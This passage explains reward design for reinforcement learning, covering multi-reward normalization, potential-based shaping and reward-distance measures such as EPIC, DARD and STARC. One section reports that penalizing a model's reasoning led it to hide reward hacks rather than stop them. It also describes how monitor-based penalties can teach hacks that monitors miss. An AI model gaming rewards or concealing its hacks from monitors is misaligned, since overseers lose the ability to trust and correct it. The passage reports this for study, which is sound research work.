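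When a designer adds several rewards together, GRPO's normalization can also erase the difference between meeting one requirement and meeting two, because it scales the totals by the group's spread. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. Totals of 0 and 1 give relative scores of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2.

A method called GDPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. Totals of 0 and 1 give −0.71 and 0.71, as they do under GRPO, but totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and 1.41. A further normalization over the whole batch keeps the numbers from growing as the designer adds rewards. On a tool-use task with separate rewards for correctness and format, a small model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs, compared with 30.2% for GRPO. The share of correctly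 formatted outputs was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO.

Liu and colleagues also trained models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Under both algorithms, a small model first learned to write short answers, which is easier than learning to solve the problems correctly, and its accuracy dropped. With a larger model, reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often it broke the limit. Liu and colleagues then used an on-off gate that rewards a short answer only if it is correct. The table shows the larger model's results on AIME, a difficult maths competition.

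| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate made the model more accurate but less concise, as a designer who puts correctness first would want. But the benefit depended on the algorithm. With GRPO, the gate lowered accuracy on three of the other four maths tests. Verma lists GDPO among the ideas that failed in his own runs.

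When safety scores are graded rather than 0 or 1, normalizing them separately can make a trivial lapse count as much as a severe one. If a group of two answers has safety scores of 1 and 0.95, the normalized scores are 0.71 and −0.71, the same as for scores of 1 and 0. Dividing by a fixed number instead of the group's spread would preserve the difference in severity.

### The grader scores only what it can see

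If the grader misses a violation, it gives s = 1, and neither a product nor a gate reduces the reward. Training may then teach the model to hide violations instead of avoiding them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before answering.

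Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives measurements from a small run that applied a penalty to the model's reasoning and was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less.

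If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who looked only for suspicious words in the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working well.

Google cites the case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's safe-completion graders also receive only the prompt and the final answer. This avoids directly pressuring the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, but it means the safety score covers only the answer. If an agent can delete files or send money, the grader also needs a record of the agent's actions, which Plaut's evaluators had.

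Even a grader with the full record can miss bad behavior. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalizing the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect. Their algorithm instead confines what the model learns from a flagged attempt to a separate set of parameters, which the researchers delete after training. In tests with small models and simple monitors, this prevented both the hacks the monitors had detected and those they had missed, and the models still learned the intended task.

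## Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Rewards added to guide an agent can teach it unintended behaviour, as they did with Verma's search agent. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, as Klassen (2016) recounts in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

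The 1999 paper that the slides present, by Ng, Harada and Russell, offers a remedy, which is to charge the agent for moving away what it earned for moving closer. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, usually a higher one nearer the goal. On each step from a state s to a state s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

### Why the extra reward cancels

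Take an episode of three steps that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. After discounting, the three extra rewards are

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The terms containing Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) cancel, so the sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For an episode of T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took.

If the final state has a potential of zero, shaping adds only −Φ(s₀) to the return. The agent can't influence its starting state, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. This preserves the ranking of all policies, including flawed ones, which is why some measures of the distance between reward functions ignore shaping.

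Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged even if the potential is wrong or changes during training, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this.

### The conditions

The potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99 and a starting potential of 0, entering the first earns 990 and entering the second earns about 110, so shaping makes the agent prefer the state with a reward of 0. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the original rewards of 0 and 100.

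Grześ applies the same rule to episodes that stop at a time limit. If the designer keeps the usual potential at the limit, the error is γᵀΦ(s_T). With γ = 0.99, this is about 37% of the final potential after 100 steps and 4% after 324. Without discounting (γ = 1), every policy must also eventually reach an end state with probability 1.

The potential can depend only on the state. Motor force is an action, so a designer can't turn the cart-pole's small-force term into a potential unless the state includes the last force applied.

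Training algorithms that rescale rewards can also weaken the guarantee. *TACO* (2026) uses a difference of potentials to train language models that use tools. It applies the difference to whole attempts under GRPO's normalization, so it presents the theorem as an argument for the form of the reward, not a guarantee for the whole method.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without the potential-based form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Such a reward may still be harmless in the designer's own environment, but showing this requires knowing something about that environment.

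In a task that never ends, a survival bonus of 1 per step with γ = 0.99 is the same as shaping with a constant potential of −100, because 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1. The bonus therefore doesn't change which policy is best. If a fall can end the episode, the zero-potential rule would require an extra reward of 100 on the final step. The usual survival bonus omits this reward, so it discourages falling.

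### Hovering near the goal

An ordinary tolerance term is not potential-based, because the agent earns it again on every step. In a hypothetical example, a robot next to its goal has a tolerance score of 0.9, and entering the goal earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The table shows the returns from that position with γ = 0.99.

| Use of the score | Hover forever | Enter the goal |
|---|---|---|
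| None | 0 | 10 |
| Ordinary reward term | 90 | 10 |
| Potential | −0.9 | 9.1 |

If the score is added directly to the reward, a robot that hovers forever collects 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90, so the best policy avoids the goal. If the score is used as a potential, each step of hovering adds 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009, which totals −0.9 if the robot hovers forever. Entering the goal also adds −0.9, so the gap between the two choices is 10, as it was without the score.

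*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes. A bonus that the agent can earn only once stops it from prolonging the episode to collect the bonus again, but can still change which route is best.

An ordinary reward term is the right choice when the task is to stay in a state. The cart-pole's reward for an upright pole should accumulate, because the designer wants the pole to stay up. If that reward were used only as a potential, with no other reward, a policy that balanced the pole would have the same return as one that left it hanging.

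### A safety gate can reward retreating

Multiplying a shaping term by a safety factor, or gate, stops the shaping terms from cancelling. Suppose a robot moves between a far position with a potential of 0 and a near one with a potential of 1, and the safety factor is 1 for a safe move and 0 for an unsafe one.

| Reward | Advance safely | Retreat unsafely | Round trip, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
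| Shaping without a gate | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Shaping multiplied by the gate | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Gate inside the potential | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |

With the gate outside, the robot gains 0.99 by advancing safely and loses nothing by retreating unsafely. Repeating this cycle forever is worth about 50. The gate encourages the unsafe moves it was meant to discourage because it removes the penalty for retreating, just as a factor below 1 would reduce it.

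The solution is to multiply progress by safety first and use the product as the potential. When the robot retreats, the potential falls from 1 to 0, so the extra reward is negative whether or not the move was safe. This requires safety to be a property of the state.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested a bonus with a similar flaw. Agents had to cross a small grid through a single opening, either in a wall or in a line of lava. The bonus rewarded them for reducing their straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalize them for moving away. Stepping back and forth between two squares was worth about 2, while reaching the goal was worth less than 1, and none of the 20 agents learned to reach the goal. When the same distance served as a proper potential, 17 of 20 agents learned to reach it.

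Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, put the gate inside the potential. For a simulated racing car, the potential is

Φ = S + S × L + S × L × (sum of comfort scores)

S is 0 if the car hits a wall and 1 otherwise, L scores progress around the lap, and the comfort scores cover speed limits, steering and smooth control. Comfort therefore counts only to the extent that the car is safe and making progress.

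The method outperformed the other rewards on a hard task in which a two-legged walker had to cross holes and obstacles. The walker was safe and reached its target in 85% of test episodes, compared with 29% under the environment's own reward and 3% under weighted sums. On flat ground, the environment's own reward did slightly better, at 99% compared with 96% for the method.

### Hints can be potentials, but requirements cannot

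A potential is well suited to information about how to reach the goal, such as the distance to a door, the height of a pole that has to swing up, or the number of subgoals completed. Wrong information may waste training time, but it doesn't change what the designer asked for.

The safety requirement, by contrast, is supposed to change the best policy. Suppose a delivery robot earns a return of 10 by cutting past an occupied workbench and 8 by going round it. The designer gives the space beside the bench a potential of −5. With γ = 0.99, the robot loses 4.95 on entering that space and gets 5 back on leaving one step later, which is worth 4.95 after discounting, so the shortcut is still better by 2. An ordinary penalty of 5 per step beside the bench would make the longer route better.

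The lava experiment is consistent with this. Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the potential of squares next to lava, which didn't noticeably change the speed of learning or the number of early deaths. The only opening is also next to lava, so the lower potential discouraged the correct route too.

A designer can instead enforce safety outside the potential. Berducci and colleagues end the episode when the car crashes. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses a similar potential but treats safety as a constraint, separate from the shaping. Shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect the safety costs, so the best policy that satisfies the constraint stays the same.

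A potential can give early warning of a violation once something else enforces the safety requirement. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the pole's closeness to vertical as a potential in a cart-pole test. The agent earned a reward of 1 per step until the pole tilted too far or the cart left its permitted range. With suitable settings, agents trained with the potential learned faster and reached better policies than agents without shaping.

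Designers should write comfort terms as potentials only if they accept that the terms will not change which policy is best. In the study by Berducci and colleagues, adding the terms raised the share of time the car stayed below its maximum speed from 36% to 99%. The theorem cannot explain this increase, because shaping does not change how policies rank. Training may have stopped before it found the best policy, or several policies may have been equally good.

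The formula may also be a cause. It leaves out γ, although the training settings list γ = 0.99, so the car in effect earns an ordinary reward of 1% of its potential on every step. The formula also doesn't set the final potential to zero. A designer who needs smooth steering after longer training should reward it with an ordinary reward term.

### Starting estimates and the level of the potential

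Shaping can speed up learning or slow it down. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a Q-learning agent with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ. The effect of shaping therefore depends on the Q-values the agent would otherwise have started with.

Müller and Kudenko worked out when the head start helps. The first time a Q-learning agent tries an action, its estimate for that action rises only if

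r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

where r is the ordinary reward and Q₀ is the starting estimate. If r is −1 on every step and Q₀ is 0, even a good move usually lowers the estimate, so the agent turns to other actions instead of repeating it.

Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-final state shifts the reward by b on every step except the last. Müller and Kudenko recommend b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, which removes the mismatch. They tested this on a grid with γ = 0.95, a reward only at the goal, and starting estimates Q₀ of −1, 0 and 1. The matching shifts were −0.05, 0 and 0.05 per step. In each case, only the agents with the matching shift learned the best route within 250,000 steps, although the potential always pointed straight to the goal.

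The shift also changes the reward for ending an episode. When every step had a reward of −1, the matching shift for Q₀ = 0 added 20 to the reward for ending anywhere, including at the time limit. Some runs learned quickly, while others got stuck around a state where an earlier episode had hit the time limit.

Shaping can also give small movements a reward with the wrong sign. With γ = 0.99, a robot that improves its potential from 0.9 to 0.905 receives 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.9, or about −0.004. From 0.9, it has to gain more than 0.009 in one step to receive a positive reward. A robot that chooses an action many times a second may rarely gain that much in one step. With negative potentials, a small retreat can earn a positive reward.

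### When a good potential helps

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials on their grids, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and one on the shortest path around obstacles. The agents saw only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares nearest to them. The table gives results for the lava grid, with ten training runs per entry. Success is the average over all of training, and early deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million steps.

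| Shaping | Success, 7 × 7 | Success, 5 × 5 | Early deaths, 7 × 7 | Early deaths, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 44% | 23% | 19% |
| Straight-line distance | 45% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| Shortest path | 84% | 79% | 29% | 43% |

The shortest-path potential led the agents to the opening, which they had trouble finding on their own. The straight-line potential often pointed into the lava and gave no clear benefit. On the grid with a wall instead of lava, agents with the smaller view learned well without shaping, averaging 94%. The straight-line potential lowered this average to 82%, and 3 of the 10 agents with the shortest-path potential never learned. Shaping is most useful when the agent struggles to find the goal by exploring, and can hinder learning otherwise.

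Even a perfect potential may not help. In theory, the best potential is the highest return achievable from each state, because every best action then has a shaped value of zero and every other action has a negative one. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this potential in a trading game with a known solution. Over five pairs of training runs, shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, but the 95% interval, from −5.00 to 8.14, included zero.

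These agents used PPO, which may explain part of the result. PPO learns from the difference between what happened and what its critic predicted. Once the critic has learned to predict the shaped return, the potential cancels out of that difference, so shaping gives a head start only while the critic is still learning.

Designers rarely know the highest achievable return, so Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, used the agent's current estimate of it, multiplied by a scale, as the potential. On 40 Atari video games, this improved scores by more than 10% in 21 games and lowered them in 6. This count somewhat overstates the benefit, because they picked the best of six scales for each game after five runs at each scale. Their proof that learning converges covers only positive scales below about 0.005 for the discount factor they used, while the scales they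 tested on Atari ranged from 0.5 to 10.

Shaping can also upset the balance between goal and safety during training. *RECREG* (2026) reports that an automated form of potential-based shaping made one algorithm for safety-constrained tasks collapse to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.

### More deaths early in training

The straight-line potential more than doubled early deaths on the lava grid, although it left the best policy unchanged. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase based on the zero-potential rule, which gives lava a potential of 0 because it ends the episode. Their potentials otherwise run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, so an agent halfway to the goal receives +0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about +0.12 for a step towards the goal.

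Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same total shaping reward, so the task reward still makes the goal the better choice. An untrained agent has not yet learned this and reacts to the large immediate reward. In a simulator, the extra deaths only waste training time, but on a real robot each one could require a repair.

Adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end would turn the reward for stepping into lava into a penalty, but it would also penalize reaching the goal by nearly 1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried this shift only on the grid without lava, where 2 of the 10 agents trained with it never learned, compared with none of those trained without shaping.

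## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Shaping can change almost every value in a reward function without changing the best policy. Comparing two reward functions value by value can therefore show differences that don't affect what an ideal agent does. A reward distance is a single number that excludes these differences, and a designer can compute it without training a policy on either reward.

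The usual alternative is to train an agent on the new reward and watch what it does. That takes longer, and a good result can mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a designer who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. The trained agent goes to A, so the reward passes the test. But if something later blocks the way to A, the agent goes to C, the state the designer likes least. A bad result is ambiguous too, because either the reward or the training algorithm may be at fault.

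### Why subtraction misleads

Suppose one reward gives a robot 1 for each step it stays upright and another gives 100. They differ by 99 on every such step, but the same policies are best under both. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for an upright step differ by only 0.02, but under the second the robot does best by falling over.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant to the reward on every step also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as does potential-based shaping. A useful distance is unaffected by scale, offset and shaping but still reflects a change of sign.

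### EPIC, step by step

Gleave and colleagues call their distance Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It starts by putting each reward function into a canonical form, which removes shaping and offset. For a transition from state s to state s′ by action a, the canonical reward is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions that the program draws at random and independently of each other, from distributions the designer chooses.

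To see why shaping disappears, suppose a designer adds a potential Φ, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for the transition. The average reward for leaving s′ falls by Φ(s′), and the formula multiplies that average by γ, so the γΦ(s′) term cancels. The average reward for leaving s falls by Φ(s), and the formula subtracts that average, so the −Φ(s) term cancels too. The last average removes what remains, the potential's average level and any constant added to the reward.

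The program then draws a set of transitions from a coverage distribution, also the designer's choice, and computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over that set. Correlation ignores scale. The distance is

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the canonical rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are perfectly negatively correlated.

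A simpler method is to correlate the returns of whole episodes under the two rewards. When Gleave and colleagues tried this on a task with random starting positions, they got a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards. Shaping adds a different amount to the return from each starting state, which disturbs the correlation. With EPIC, the distance between the same two rewards was less than 0.001.

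EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, which helps when the true reward is hard to query, for example because people have to supply it. A researcher can fit a stand-in that is easy to compute, then compare new rewards with it. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, and a new reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the new reward is within 0.15 of the true one.

EPIC's theory assumes tasks that never end, so EPIC can miss important differences between rewards when episodes do end. If the sampled transitions stop where the episodes stop, a survival bonus of 1 per step adds the same constant to every sampled reward. EPIC then gives a distance of 0 between the reward with the bonus and the reward without it, even though the bonus can determine whether a robot does better by walking or by falling.

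### The distance between an average and a product

In a small invented example, the goal score and the safety score are each 0 or 1, and the reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in. The averages in the canonical form then reduce to the mean reward, so canonicalisation only subtracts a constant. The distance therefore depends only on the correlation between the raw rewards.

| Goal | Safety | Average | Product |
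|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the four cases are equally likely, the correlation is 0.82 and the distance is 0.30. If the sample contains only the first and last cases, the distance is 0, because the average and the product differ only when the agent meets one requirement and fails the other.

### What a small distance guarantees

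Gleave and colleagues proved that EPIC limits regret, the return an agent loses under the intended reward because it optimised a different one. If R is the intended reward, then

regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of R) × distance/(1 − γ)

The size of R is the root mean square of its values. K describes how well the sampled transitions cover what the two best policies do. If a transition is 100 times as likely under one of those policies as in the sample, K must be at least 100. In a finite environment, sampling every transition equally often keeps K at or below the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Even with only 100 states and four actions, that limit is 40,000.

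The bound holds for any dynamics, so it also covers an environment the designer has not yet seen. However, two rewards can be far apart without causing any regret. For example, if an environment moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, all policies get the same expected return.

This independence from dynamics can be useful. In one example on a 3-by-3 grid, two reward functions have the same best route as long as every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, one of them favours a detour away from a heavily penalised edge. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, while training an agent on a grid where every move succeeds would reveal no difference.

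The computation is fairly fast. On a task where a point accelerates along a line, a quick version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, and a more precise version took just under two hours. Training policies on the five rewards, with three runs each, would have taken about four hours.

To test whether distance predicts performance, Gleave and colleagues trained agents in a small maze on rewards learned by different methods. They then moved the wall and trained new agents on the same rewards. The table gives each reward's distance from the true one for three sets of transitions, and the agents' return under the true reward (closer to zero is better).

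| Reward | Random moves | Expert | Mixture | Return | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| From preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| From demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| From demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
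| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, the two with small distances train good agents and the two with large distances train bad ones. This is good evidence that a distance of 0.5 is worse than one of 0.05, but no evidence that 0.03 is better than 0.06, because the preference reward had a larger distance than the fitted one and still did better after the wall moved.

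### Rare violations

Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward in the table to make their own method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. An agent moving at random rarely gets there, and an expert has no reason to go. The distance measured on expert transitions is therefore the smallest of any reward tested, but agents trained on this reward do about as badly as the worst in the table. The distance is large only when measured on a mixture of expert and random transitions, where expert moves take the agent around the wall and random moves take it off the expert's path.

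Safety violations in training data are often just as rare. Suppose one reward scores only the goal, and another multiplies that score by safety, so that a violation earns nothing. The two differ only when the agent reaches the goal and commits a violation. If this happens in a share q of the sampled transitions, and the rest split evenly between safe success and failure, the distance is √(q/(1 + q)).

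| Successes with a breach, as a share of the sample | Distance |
|---|---|
| 33% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 |

When 1% of transitions contain such a breach, the goal-only reward is as close to the reward with the veto as the preference reward was to the true reward on expert transitions, so by that standard it would count as a good copy. But if breaching makes the goal easier to reach, an agent trained on the goal-only reward will breach every time and earn nothing under the reward with the veto. When only 0.01% of transitions contain such a breach, a sample of 1,000 will include none about nine times out of ten, and the measured distance will then be exactly 0.

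The regret bound still holds here, but it is too loose to be useful. The trained agent breaches the safety requirement on every step, and the sample has a breach on one step in a hundred, so K is at least 100. With γ = 0.99, the bound allows a loss of about 11,200, but no policy can lose more than 100.

A large distance can be just as misleading. Suppose a third reward gives 1 for the goal and subtracts 10 for a breach. At a breach rate of 1%, its distance from the reward with the veto is 0.47, although both are highest when the goal is reached without a breach. The goal-only reward, which has no penalty for breaches, is 0.10 from the reward with the veto. Correlation gives weight to frequent and large differences in reward, but neither the frequency nor the size of these differences determines which behaviour is best.

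The designer can partly fix this by choosing the transitions deliberately. If a third of the sampled transitions are successes with a breach, the distance between the goal-only reward and the reward with the veto rises to 0.50. But the designer has to know in advance what a breach looks like, and the spot in the maze is an example of what can go wrong otherwise.

### Keeping to transitions that can happen

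EPIC's canonical form samples states independently, so many of the transitions it scores are impossible. For example, a robot may move from one end of a room to the other in a single step. A handwritten reward formula still returns a sensible value for such a jump, but a reward model trained on real movements may return an almost arbitrary value.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replaced the random states with ones a transition model predicts. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, uses

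C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where S′ is a state the agent could reach from s in one step and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The last term still pairs states that may not follow each other, but they are at least close together. The correlation and the distance formula are the same as in EPIC.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Agents trained with a reward model fitted to a shaped version of the true reward did at least as well as agents trained with the true reward. The model's distance from the true reward was 0.69 under EPIC, about the same as for an unrelated reward, and 0.03 under DARD.

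The second test used a simulated robot arm. The true reward trained agents to a return of 82.

| Learned reward | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82 |
| From preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 33 |

DARD ranks the two rewards correctly, while EPIC reverses them. However, the DARD distances of the nearly perfect reward and the poor one differ by only 0.014, and a designer who saw only the poor reward's distance of 0.064 would have no reason to worry. The distances hardly changed when Wulfe and colleagues replaced the simulator with a transition model learned from data.

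Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly for smooth rewards with short time steps, and many tolerance functions on robots fit that description. If the reward depends only on the next state, two of DARD's averages cancel, and the canonical reward is the score of the state reached minus the average score of the states the agent could have reached.

This difference is tiny with a fast controller. In a hundredth of a second, a motor that can accelerate a cart at 10 m/s² moves it about half a millimetre. That changes the tolerance score by about 0.0003 for a cart 1 m off centre with DeepMind's margin of 2 m. If a learned reward has errors of 0.01, DARD mostly compares the errors. Rewards that the designer wrote as formulas have no such noise, so the problem is much smaller for them.

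### Bounding regret from both sides

A distance that uses the dynamics can also give more information about regret. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Besides scale and shaping, these distances ignore differences that don't change the expected reward of any action. For example, if an action leads to two squares with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 for landing on them have the same expected value as 5 and 5. EPIC can count this difference as distance, although no policy can gain from it.

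The simplest canonical form in the family needs a fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, and its value function V, the expected return from each state under that policy:

C(s, a) = average over next states S′ of [R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)]

The canonical reward for an action is how much better that action is than what the fixed policy would do on average. The program divides each canonical reward by its overall size to remove differences in scale, then measures how far apart the results are.

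Suppose the second reward ranks policy 2 at least as high as policy 1. An agent that switches from policy 1 to policy 2 then loses, under the first reward, at most

U × (best return − worst return) × distance

where the returns are those under the first reward. There are also always two policies, with policy 2 again ranked at least as high by the second reward, for which the loss is at least L times the same product. U and L are positive constants. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both properties can differ from these only by bounded factors.

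Both bounds cover any pair of policies, including the flawed ones that training usually produces, while Gleave and colleagues' original bound covers only optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound compares the loss with the size of the reward values, which can be very large even if the best and worst policies earn almost the same. A loss of 1 is serious if the best policy earns only 1.1 more than the worst. They prove that EPIC gives no upper bound of the kind they use, and no lower bound under any of the definitions of regret they considered. They also show that DARD can give a nonzero distance between two reward functions that rank all policies identically, because rewards for impossible transitions can affect it.

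This approach can give a rare breach the same weight as a common outcome. Suppose a task has a single decision with three actions, which lead to failure, safe success and success with a breach. Exact calculation counts each action once, however rarely anyone has tried it, and gives an EPIC distance of 0.50 between the goal-only reward and the reward with the veto. In a large environment, the program has to estimate the distance from samples, so the result again depends on how often the sampling reaches a breach.

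Skalse and colleagues compared 223 ways of measuring distance on 49,152 pairs of random rewards, in random environments with 32 states and four actions. For each measure, they computed the correlation between distance and regret. The correlation was 0.856 for their method, 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. A version of their method that adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones reached 0.873. The advantage is consistent, but random rewards lack the structure of designed ones, and the test again considered regret only for the best policies.

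On a continuous robot-arm task, the estimates were much rougher. The true reward and a shaped copy of it should be at distance 0 on a scale that runs to 2, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed reward. These estimates are in the right order, and Skalse and colleagues attribute the inflated values to noise that can only add to the total. A designer could use such estimates to rank several candidates, but not to certify that one is close enough to the true reward.

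The distance is also specific to one environment, so the designer has to compute it again if the floor becomes slippery. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a real limitation, since any simulator good enough for training can supply the transitions. For a robot whose working conditions are uncertain, EPIC still has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the dynamics.

### When the data cover few transitions

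Engineers often have only a log of past behaviour. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) points out how little such a log covers. A 10-by-10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400 different transitions. EPIC's standard estimate divides by the number of transitions there would be if none were missing, so the missing ones distort the averages and some of the shaping is not removed.

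When transitions are missing, the reward that EPIC canonicalises can vary with shaping. In one experiment, a reward was shaped at random 1,000 times, and a single transition with an underlying reward of 1 was canonicalised each time. With all transitions present, the result was always the same. With a third of them missing, the standard deviation was 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36.

The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages rewards over states that follow one another in the data. These averages alone would leave some shaping behind, so SRRD adds four more, taken one step further ahead, to cancel it. If the data include nearly all the transitions that follow the agent's real movements, the shaping that remains is at most M/(3Z), where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward. This limit is twice as high for DARD and three times as high for EPIC.

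SRRD and DARD both take more computation than EPIC. With 1,000 transitions and 1,000 state-action pairs for the averages, EPIC needs on the order of a million reward values, while the other two need a billion.

On 20-by-20 grids where the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC was barely better than plain correlation with no canonical form at recognising shaped copies, and SRRD was much better than EPIC and DARD. Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from, by finding the most similar rewards with known owners. SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, often by only a few percentage points. For game scores in StarCraft II, its accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC.

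Telling agents apart is a different task from predicting regret, and the experiments did not train policies to test whether SRRD predicts regret. SRRD also does not help with rare violations. It repairs the canonical form when transitions are missing, but it still computes the correlation over the transitions in the log. If the log contains no violations, SRRD will not distinguish two rewards that differ only on violations.

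### Distance to the reference and success on the task

In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reported a large practical test of EPIC on four systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, an algorithm trains policies on it, and the model revises the code after seeing the results. The study measured the distance between the best reward of each round and the reference reward, which comes with the task and which the model never sees. It used ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and four simulated movement tasks, with ten searches per task and five rounds per search.

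The generated rewards were clearly closer to the reference than random rewards were. On the arm tasks, the average distance was about 0.2 for three systems and about 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On the movement tasks, the distances were between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. Revision generally did not bring the generated rewards closer to the reference. On the arm tasks, the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds in one of 40 combinations of system and task, and rose in ten.

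Distance also did not predict success. Its rank correlation with the benchmark score was −0.08 over the arm tasks and +0.08 over the movement tasks. On individual tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.4 to +0.4.

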